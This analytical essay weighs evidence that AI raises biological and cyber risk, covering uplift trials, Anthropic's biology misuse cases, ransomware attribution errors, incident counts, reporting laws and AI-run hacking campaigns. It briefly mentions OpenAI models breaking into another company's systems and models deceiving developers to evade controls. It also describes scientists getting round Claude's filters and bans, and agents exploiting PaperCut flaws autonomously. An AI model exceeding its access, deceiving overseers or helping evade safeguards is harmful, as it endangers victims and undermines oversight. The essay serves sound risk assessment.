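In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded from examples of model output that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Such examples can show that a model gives good guidance, but they can't show whether people can follow it, which is what the laboratory and computer results disagree about.

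AI might also supply some of the missing judgement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* was an early attempt to test this. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups of five and asked them to make bacteria produce a protein, a common three-day procedure. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet.

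With groups that small, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 26 percent of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell how much AI contributed. After a second attempt, four of five in the AI group had succeeded. The control group's total is uncertain because the paper describes one additional success, which would make two, but gives a total of three.

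The pilot's observations may be more useful than its counts. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The text-based o1 seemed to fix this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

More recently, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested judgement in *LabBench*, a different test from the older LAB-Bench. They took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents everything the laboratory knew at the time, and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right experiment to run next, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

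The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. The result still fits Jia and colleagues' distinction between answering a well-posed question and deciding which question matters. Models released in 2026 are much better at the first, and a novice working alone can't easily make up for their weakness at the second.

### Novices and experts

A trial with novices can miss the people closest to being dangerous, such as experts who lack one piece of knowledge and may need much less help than a novice.

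The size of the uplift is a poor guide to the added risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI raises the chance of success for each of 1,000 determined novices tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of successes rises by 0.09. Suppose it also raises the chance for each of five determined experts from 2 to 5 percent. That is only a 2.5-fold gain, but it adds 0.15 expected successes. With enough additional novices, or few enough experts, the novices would add more, so both groups matter.

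Anthropic ran a small trial with experts and described it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence to write a complete laboratory plan for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, and twelve also had a version of Mythos Preview trained not to refuse. Everyone had 16 hours. Graders marked the plans out of 96 and checked 18 places where an error would make the whole procedure fail.

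The reported scores for this trial are 0.64 of full marks with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, an improvement Anthropic calls significant. But plans written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, and the best one contained two. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Nobody produced a complete plan, and Anthropic adds that even a perfect plan would be hard for an expert to carry out.

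A control group of six is very small, and the results for older models show how noisy such trials can be. Plans written with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The newer model probably wasn't worse, since each group had only ten people and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

This trial also helps separate the explanations for the laboratory result. Nobody had to do any physical work, and the participants were trained biologists, yet every plan would have failed. Poor use of the model doesn't seem to be the main reason either, because when Anthropic had Mythos Preview write five plans on its own, with extra tools, they averaged 4.0 critical failures, hardly better than the biologists' 4.3. The model's knowledge and judgement still limited results on this harder task in the spring of 2026.

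The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives a more alarming result on a similar task. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). It seems odd that novices could write feasible plans when biologists with a newer model could not.

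The studies' different standards probably explain most of the disagreement. The institute counted a plan as feasible if it scored at least 5 out of 10, and it confirmed the scoring by trying out selected plans in a laboratory. Anthropic looked for any of 18 fatal errors in a procedure it chose for its difficulty. The findings "feasible" and "would fail" are therefore compatible, and a headline that quotes either finding without its standard is hard to interpret.

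The institute also reports that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for people without AI, so these findings don't establish uplift.

Experts' impressions suggest that Mythos Preview gives moderate help. Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to rate its usefulness for planning a catastrophic attack from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several thought it helped most in the areas they knew least, but one of them warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. The specialists also found that the model tended to build on flawed ideas instead of challenging them, which is a serious problem for users who can't recognize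 the flaws themselves.

Legitimate research shows a similar gap between desk work and lab work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

### The studies side by side

People still cite two studies from 2024 to argue that chatbots add nothing. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people of mixed expertise plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between those with AI and those without. The participants used public models, which often refused to help. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students. On a 10-point scale, AI raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither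 gain was statistically significant.

OpenAI measured larger gains from AI for experts than for beginners, but it gave the experts a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The difference may therefore reflect the model rather than the user. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest.

| Study | Participants | Models | Task | Result with AI, against internet only | 95% interval or significance |
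|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 36 of mixed expertise | 2023 | Written attack plan | Little difference | Not significant |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Written answers | +0.88 and +0.25 points out of 10 | Not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | Three-day laboratory procedure | 3 of 5, against 1 of 5 | Too small to test |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2%, against 6.6% (risk ratio 0.79) | 0.24 to 2.62 |
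| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mid-2025 | Questions and coding | Over 17%, against about 5% (odds ratio 4.16) | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Up to October 2025 | Written laboratory plan | Odds ratio 4.7 | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Anthropic | 18 biologists with PhDs | Mythos Preview, 2026 | Written laboratory plan | 0.64, against 0.37 | Significant, according to Anthropic |

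The written tasks with models from 2025 onwards all show a clear benefit, but the laboratory tasks do not. Averaging the rows into a single figure for uplift would be wrong because they measure different steps. A person needs both a sound plan and the ability to carry it out, so a large gain in planning can produce a small gain in finished work while execution remains difficult. The same gain in planning could matter much more to someone who already has the practical skills.

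The table has no row for experts working in a laboratory, or for novices using 2026 models there. As of early December 2026, no controlled trial of either kind appears to be public. Righetti has called on researchers to start piloting expert trials now. He expects them to be much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

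A trial with three groups doing the same harmless task could do more to settle the disagreement among the existing studies. One group would have only the internet, the second would also have a 2026 model, and the third would have the internet and a correct plan written by a specialist. If the group with the plan did no better than the internet group, hands-on skill would be the main barrier, and better models would matter less. If the group with the plan did much better and the AI group matched it, bad advice would have been the barrier, and the newer models would have removed it. The trial would need about 115 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 18 to 32 percent, the most that good advice might have achieved in the DNA assembly task.

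## Check reported cases of misuse

Uplift trials measure what AI could add to an attack, but their participants are assigned tasks. Reports of actual misuse show what people try to do with AI on their own. These reports cover only cases that someone noticed, and readers usually see only that person's summary. To judge a report, readers can ask who observed the misuse, what shows that the people involved used AI, what the AI added, whether the attempt succeeded, and whether anyone independent has confirmed the case.

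Reports of misuse are limited by what the reporter can see. A developer can read the prompts people send to its model but rarely learns what they did next, while a victim sees the damage but can seldom tell whether a chatbot helped cause it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and test-fired one. Within hours, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong, so Anthropic inferred that the test had failed. If the rocket had flown as planned, the company might never have learned the result.

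An AI developer's log of a conversation comes close to proof that someone used AI, while an analyst's impression that some malware looks machine-written is much weaker evidence. It is harder to establish what the AI added, because real attacks have no control group.

Independent confirmation can support less of a report than it seems to. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that hijacked hotel Wi-Fi networks, and Microsoft had reported on the same method in July 2026. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the attacks took place, but any claim about how much of the work Claude did needs separate support.

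### The five biology cases

Anthropic's report includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence before.

| The work | What Claude did | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more harmful | Nothing on the original request; later, it edited research write-ups and wrote code for the platform that carried the users' requests | Filters blocked the application, and the platform's operator began sending refused requests to other companies' models |
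| Plans for experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Data analysis, study design and editing over several weeks | Filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant application on how the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity | Drafted the whole application in about an hour | The filters let it through, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| A catalogue of venom molecules, with software to optimise them, aimed at new medicines | Helped to build both | Very little until Anthropic banned the account |
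| The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and the progress reports | Very little until Anthropic banned the accounts |

Anthropic observed all five cases in its own records, so the scientists almost certainly used Claude. Outsiders can't confirm much else, because the company withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. It withheld them partly to protect the scientists, and wrote that "we do not assert that they intended harm".

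Claude's contribution varied widely. Anthropic judged Claude's help in the bird flu case mainly clerical. In the smallpox-family case, Claude supplied the central hypothesis and the experimental design, which is real research work if the design was sound. Nobody has published an assessment of that design, and the plans in Anthropic's expert trial of Mythos Preview typically contained several fatal errors.

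The cases are good evidence of interest. Scientists who work on dangerous pathogens and toxins want American AI models enough to get around a ban on using them. The evidence of uplift is much thinner, since nobody knows how the same projects would have gone without Claude. There is no evidence of harm: Anthropic reported no attack, no injury and no finished weapon. Anthropic itself did not take them as a sign that a biological attack aided by Claude was imminent. It saw them as evidence of dual-use research by people linked to hostile states who routinely evade its controls. (Dual-use research can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.)

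The cases are mostly evidence about the access part of the risk pathway, and that evidence is not reassuring. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the chikungunya case, the platform's operator returned within days. Anthropic doesn't know how much the other companies' models helped, so its filters may have changed which model the scientists used without changing what they could do.

In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) quoted Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who warned that it was "not possible to determine" whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military institutes, including American ones, also study diseases to protect their troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at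 the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and any other sign that the country had an active programme.

The scientists' efforts to hide do little to separate the two explanations, even though they look more incriminating. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the regions concerned, so a scientist there has to disguise their location to use it at all, whether for a vaccine or a weapon. Among such users, evading the block is about equally likely under either explanation, a likelihood ratio of about 1. In the toxin case, it is more telling that the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports. Someone in a weapons programme would have reason to do that, but so would a scientist guarding unpublished results.

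Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and making them public, but he was concerned that it did so voluntarily. No federal policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks large enough to threaten national security, and a company less interested in the subject could have seen the same activity and not reported it.

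News coverage left out some of these distinctions. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* and Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* both described scientists using the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not alleged. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* was more careful and reported that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

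Some of the coverage was also too reassuring. The headline of Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) and the subtitle of Gounder's article, with its "five concerning chats", gave the impression that Anthropic had stopped the work. In three of the five cases, Claude did most of what the scientists asked before Anthropic banned them.

The five cases are also a poor guide to how common such work is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had found. More broadly, it found about 35 separate research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, but it did not report how many were worrying. If it repeated the same search every few months and published the number of worrying efforts, outsiders could see whether the problem was growing.

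### How attribution goes wrong

A loose link to AI can be reported as a precise statistic. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", which lock a victim's files until the victim pays. The MIT Sloan School of Management published it as a working paper, and two of its four authors worked for the security company Safe Security.

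Siegel and colleagues counted 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83 percent, to criminal groups they called AI-enabled. The 2,272 includes every recorded attack by the eight groups with that label, whether or not AI played any part in the attack. The evidence for some of the labels was also weak. For Akira, a group with 314 attacks, the cited source was a web page warning that Akira was poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, but the paper dated the group's attacks to 2023 and 2024.

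The share of attacks counted as involving AI depends heavily on the choice of label. One of the eight groups, FunkSec, accounted for 74 attacks, and a security firm had reported signs that it used AI. If AI played a part in all of FunkSec's attacks and in nobody else's, the share would be 2.6 percent.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security experts criticized it. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, said that the paper's claim was untrue and that it offered no evidence for it. Siegel replied that he and his co-authors were revising the paper, and that its main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that somebody should find a way to measure it. He may be right on both points. The withdrawal leaves the true share unknown, so citing the episode as proof that ransomware groups don't use AI would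 be just as wrong.

People can also blame AI for events just because they happen close together. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. Theories spread on social media, and by 18 November Mathis (2026) had put the supposed cause in a headline, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* But the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) that the government saw "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failed server upgrade.

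Coincidences like this are less remarkable than they feel. Suppose that outages big enough to make national news happen at random, once a week on average. The chance of five or more in a particular week is 1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24), or about 0.4 percent, but the chance of this happening in at least one week of a year is about 17 percent. The weekly average is invented, and a lower one would make the cluster more surprising.

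Grantham-Philips and colleagues also described a plausible indirect link between AI and the outages. AI tools are finding more software flaws, organisations are rushing to fix them, and hurried fixes can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such patching. That makes AI a background cause of one of the five failures, which is very different from an AI attack. If the explanation holds more widely, the share of outages that follow security patches should be rising, and companies' records could show whether it is.

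The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 is harder to classify. It might come first on a list of AI catastrophes, because the loss of about $6.3 billion is enough by itself to meet the looser definition of catastrophic harm, and Binance's own investigation found that the thieves had hijacked an AI tool.

In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance. The months of preparation, which included sham job interviews, did not need AI. An earlier theft supports his view. The FBI blamed the Binance theft on the North Korean hackers it had already held responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, with no reported help from AI.

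The AI tool played a small part in the theft, but it may still have been necessary. Without it, Binance would have kept its money only if the thieves had no other way in. Either way, the case is mainly evidence that companies create new weaknesses when they give AI tools access to valuable systems. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI has made attackers more skilled.

### What a count of incidents can show

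Individual cases are hard to judge, so people often turn to totals. *AI Hacking Incidents* is an online list of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or credibly may have. It had 289 entries on 17 November 2026.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

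The list labels 146 of the 289 cases "confirmed", 110 "strong" and 33 "suspected". A case counts as confirmed if at least one of the model's developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator has stated, with evidence, that the attackers used AI. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the confirmed cases lack a second independent publisher.

The entries also cover different kinds of misuse. All five from 2023 involve cloned voices or faked video, such as a bogus kidnapping call. These are real crimes, but they have little in common with a network break-in by an AI agent. Neither the 5 nor the 177 measures progress towards a catastrophe.

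The site carries a warning that its totals count published reports, so an increase in reporting could account for the whole rise. For example, the totals would be the same if 1,000 AI-assisted attacks took place each year and the share that reached the list rose from 0.5 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in 2024, 8 percent in 2025 and 17.7 percent in 2026.

There are good reasons to think this share rose. AI companies have begun to publish regular reports on misuse, and investigators now look for signs of AI that they would once have ignored. One company's decision to publish can change a year's total. Eight of the 27 entries for 2024 concern hacking groups that OpenAI named in two rounds of disclosures. The list's history may also matter. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) explained that he built it over a few weeks that autumn, so he had to fill in the earlier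 years afterwards, when old reports were probably harder to find.

Reporting can also hide growth. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no records with its developer. If more attackers switch to such models, the share of attacks that gets reported could fall while the number of attacks rises.

The last column of the table is better evidence of a real change than the totals. If reporting had expanded evenly, the mix of cases should have stayed about the same. If AI had also done some of the attacking in 45 percent of cases in 2024, the chance of finding none among 27 independent cases would be less than one in a million. Uneven reporting could still explain part of the shift, because publishers favour novel cases, such as attacks run by AI, over familiar ones, such as faked phone calls. But at least some of the shift is probably real, because AI agents became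 much better at hacking over the same period.

To distinguish an increase in attacks from an increase in reporting, one needs to know how much people looked for cases. The simplest way to control for this is to check a fixed number of incidents each year. If a security firm ran the same checks on 1,000 break-ins every year and found that attackers had used AI in 20 one year and 100 the next, it would have strong evidence of growth. A weaker method would be to count only cases from publishers that were active in all four years.

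The overlap between lists can also help estimate the total number of attacks, including unreported ones. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. Suppose two trackers search independently. One finds 60 attacks, the other finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The second tracker found a sixth of the first one's attacks, so it probably found about a sixth of all attacks, which puts the total near 300. The next year they find 120 and 100. If 40 are on both lists, the second tracker probably found about a third of all attacks, so the total is still about 300 and only the reporting has grown. If 20 are on both lists, the total has doubled to about 600. The method underestimates the total when famous attacks end up on every list, but it is still far better than comparing the raw counts.

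General AI incident databases have the same problem, and it is worse there. *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reported in 2025 that the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents, while the OECD's mostly automated tracker was adding about 330 a month, enough to exceed that total in four months. The gap arises because the two trackers count different things and find cases differently. An MIT tracker shows trends in severity, but MIT cautions that an AI model sorts the reports, which come from the AI Incident Database and depend on people submitting them.

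The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* draws on news stories. Its entries include Coxon's resignation and Google's plan to launch satellites carrying AI chips. It also lists a ransomware attack by AI agents as an incident, with a note that nobody had independently verified it.

Incident counts are also hard to interpret because one entry can cover many cases. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) counts a study of 832 banned accounts over a year as one entry. Anthropic, which ran the study, had banned many more accounts and chose those 832 because it knew enough about them to analyse their techniques. Another entry, OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026), is a security company's annual report. The OECD also points out that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen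 as a share of all AI news, so the choice of denominator can reverse the trend.

### What developers must report by law

Mandatory reporting could remove some of this bias, because the count would no longer depend on which companies choose to publish. California and the European Union already have such rules, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Deadline | Events that trigger a report |
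|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model's parameters; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Largely the same as in California |
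| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |

The EU code is voluntary, but it explains how developers of the most capable models can meet a binding duty in the EU's AI Act. *Position* (2024), a proposal for classifying AI security incidents, notes that this duty covers a broad range of events. It is broader than California's, since one death or serious damage to property can trigger it.

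These rules all apply mostly after something has gone badly wrong. None of the five biology cases appears to meet California's definition, because nobody was hurt and no model escaped control. Most attempts that a developer blocks also appear to fall outside it, although a rise in such attempts would be one of the earliest warnings available.

California's rule also excludes a great deal of real damage. In another case in Anthropic's report, criminals who used Claude stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. The theft would not count unless the losses passed $1 billion, and even then it might be excluded because the criminals had a role in choosing the targets. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's models did in the summer of 2026, the break-in qualifies as a loss of control under the statute only if somebody is killed or injured. Otherwise,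 it would have to qualify under another heading, such as deceiving the developer.

The duty to report also falls on developers, who often know least about the outcome. The developer of an open-weight model may never hear that someone has misused it. These rules don't require a victim such as Binance to report what an AI tool did, unless the victim also develops models the rules cover.

The public will see little of what developers do report. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Even if all 177 attacks on Miessler's list for 2026 happened, a summary could still list no incidents.

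## Measure whether cyberattacks have changed

Counts of AI misuse depend on how hard people look for AI. Security researchers also track how many software flaws are found, which ones attackers use, and how soon they use them, none of which requires detecting AI. Some of these records began before AI could help hackers much, so cybersecurity is the best field for checking predictions about AI against what happened next. The same check doesn't work in biology, because deliberate attacks with pathogens are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence about the risk.

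In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme to find flaws in widely used software with its Mythos models, and warned that the same ability could help attackers hijack systems and steal data. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, described fears of a "vulnpocalypse", in which AI uncovers a flood of flaws and attackers exploit them on a huge scale. AI has uncovered the predicted flood of flaws, but the evidence of mass exploitation is mixed.

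### What the counts measure

A publicly disclosed flaw normally gets an identifier called a CVE, and several organisations keep lists of the flaws with CVEs that attackers have exploited. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it. Attackers can also exploit a flaw after the maker has fixed it, because many customers install fixes late.

| Series | What it counts | What could move it besides AI |
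|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | New CVEs per month | More organisations issuing CVEs; a few software makers reporting many flaws at once |
| Flaws exploited | CVEs with evidence of use in a real attack | More sensors and more companies reporting what they see |
| Time to exploitation | Days from disclosure to the first known attack | Quicker detection; a change in the mix of old and new flaws |
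| Victims and losses | Organisations breached, money lost | One enormous theft; new reporting rules; the arrest of a large gang |

Disclosures of software flaws were rising long before AI could find many of them. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that submissions to the main US database grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. That is about 29 percent a year, which doubles the total every two years and eight months. In 2026, monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740. AI is the most likely reason for this sharp break. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that the Apache Software Foundation, which takes part in Glasswing, had increased the number of CVEs it published by over 170 percent.

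Counts of exploited flaws depend heavily on which flaws are included. For 2025, Google counted 127, the security company Rapid7 counted 146 and VulnCheck counted 884. Rapid7 included only newly disclosed flaws with high severity scores. Comparing one organisation's figure for 2025 with another's for 2026 could therefore show a rise or fall that didn't happen. Rapid7's count roughly doubled from 71 in 2024, so a doubling can happen without the AI models released in 2026.

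Published exploit code is a worse indicator. VulnCheck found more than 14,400 exploits for flaws disclosed in 2025, but much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. The same thing happened after the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most didn't work (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

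The recent drop in the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation is less alarming than it looks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used within 31 days of disclosure hardly changed, from 38 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in early 2026. The median fell largely because flaws disclosed more than two years earlier dropped from 26 to 19 percent of the total. A surge in disclosures can lower the median without any attacker working faster, because it gives attackers more new flaws to choose from.

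Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reported that Rapid7's median was much shorter and fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025. Rapid7 measured the time until a flaw joined a far more selective list, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. In early 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 flaws against its decoy systems, and only 12 of them were on CISA's list.

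Victims and losses matter most for judging catastrophe, but their totals are the hardest to interpret. A single huge theft can dominate a year's total, even if AI played little part in it. The number of attacks each year that cost more than, say, $10 million would be a steadier measure, because each theft adds only one.

### Google's increase and VulnCheck's 1 percent

Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) that AI was "measurably changing" how quickly vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. Its analysts rated the risk of each vulnerability on their own scale, separated zero-days from vulnerabilities that already had a fix, and compared those AI had probably found with the rest.

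*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month between January and August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month, so exploited flaws that already had a fix rose from about 2.5 to about 7. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study fixes and work out how to attack customers who have not installed them. The figures fit that explanation but aren't enough to establish that AI was responsible.

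Most of the rise in zero-days came in August, when Google counted 22. The previous seven months averaged between 9 and 10. If zero-days arrived independently at that earlier rate, the chance of 22 or more in a given month would be about 1 in 3,000. But they are not fully independent, because attackers sometimes use two flaws together, so August could be the start of a trend or one bad month.

Google also found that 50 percent of the flaws AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Google attributed much of the difference in risk to researchers pointing their AI agents at critical systems instead of scanning everything. Its ratings support this, with 58 percent of AI-found flaws rated medium risk and 39 percent low, compared with 28 and 69 percent of the others. That leaves about 3 percent of each group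 rated above medium. Apparently, AI users skip many trivial flaws, but the most dangerous flaws are not a larger share of what they find.

Even so, a large increase in flaws brings more dangerous ones. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, an increase of 167 percent. High-risk flaws are still only 3 percent of the total, but their number matters more than their share to the people who have to fix them.

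VulnCheck had been more sceptical in July. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 percent) of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. VulnCheck called this roughly the same as the 1.4 percent rate for all flaws and judged that AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

The 1.4 percent and 1.3 percent rates are not directly comparable. The 1.4 percent is the 495 flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, whatever their age, divided by the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in those months. At most 347 of the 495 were less than a year old, so attackers had used no more than about 1 percent of the new flaws by the end of June. They had used about 200, or 0.6 percent, within a month of disclosure. Attackers may therefore use AI-found flaws slightly more often than other new flaws. But the 1.3 percent rate for AI-found flaws is based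 on only 14 cases, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent, so the difference could be due to chance.

Google's and VulnCheck's findings can both be true because they measure different things. VulnCheck measured how often attackers used flaws that AI had been publicly credited with finding. Google counted flaws regardless of who found them, and most of its increase came from flaws that already had a fix. If an attacker uses AI to turn a fix into an exploit, Google's count goes up, but VulnCheck's count of 14 goes up only if AI was also credited with finding the flaw. VulnCheck's data also end in June, before the jump in August.

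Neither analysis would detect an attacker who used AI to find a flaw and kept it secret, at least until somebody noticed the flaw being exploited. This is a real possibility, since in May 2026 Google announced that it had identified the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented that.

A constant rate of exploitation would still mean more exploited flaws if the number of flaws kept growing. At 1.3 percent, 1,061 flaws include 14 exploited ones, and 10,000 would include 130. VulnCheck found, however, that by June disclosures had risen 45 percent on the previous half-year and exploited flaws only 10 percent. One explanation is that attackers already had more flaws than they had time to use. If so, AI that finds flaws helps them little, but AI that carries out the attacks could help them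 a lot.

Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Glasswing. VulnCheck could match 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had used one of those. Summarizing this as one attack from 23,000 flaws would be misleading, because some findings may be false alarms and attackers can't look up findings that nobody has published. VulnCheck's better-supported complaint was that more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy and that the company had not updated its public record.

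### The PaperCut campaign and exploit_agent

AI did much of the work in two attacks from the following months. The first began on 31 August 2026, when a hacker, probably a Russian speaker, set AI agents to work on two flaws in PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printing. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex software but used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks through a network of sensors, reconstructed what happened.

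The operation went from an empty workspace to a break-in at a real organisation in just under four hours. When the full campaign started the next morning, hundreds of agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By 2 September they had reached at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the installations were in education.

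The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 of the 395 victims. It hadn't yet tried to go further at many of the other 383, so their escape can't all be credited to defences. At a high school in the United States, the attacker went from first entry to full control in seven minutes. Some defences did work, including a web firewall that stopped the agents at one or more targets.

The campaign is good evidence for two links in the risk pathway, access and execution. The attacker used a model that no American company could switch off, and it worked on real targets at a speed that human hackers would struggle to match. The campaign also shows defences failing, since PaperCut had published its warning four days before the attack. It is weaker evidence of new kinds of attack. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that somebody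 had already exploited the same flaws as zero-days in late August. AI's clear contribution was labour, which let one operator attack hundreds of organisations at once.

The known harm was far from catastrophic. GreyNoise did not know whether the attacker intended to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access. Losses would have to average about $2.5 million at each of the 395 organisations to reach $1 billion, which is a lot for a campaign that mostly hit schools, shops and offices. The same method could do much more damage if used on hospital or power company software, depending on the flaws available and how well those organisations protect their most important systems.

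A person was still directing the PaperCut agents, which at one point stopped to ask for permission to continue. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system, which Google called exploit_agent, that apparently needed no human direction. It watches for fixes to popular web software, infers the flaw from each fix, writes an exploit and uses it. Google's analysts believe this is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish with no person involved. Two months earlier, they had said they had not seen a fully autonomous system used on real targets.

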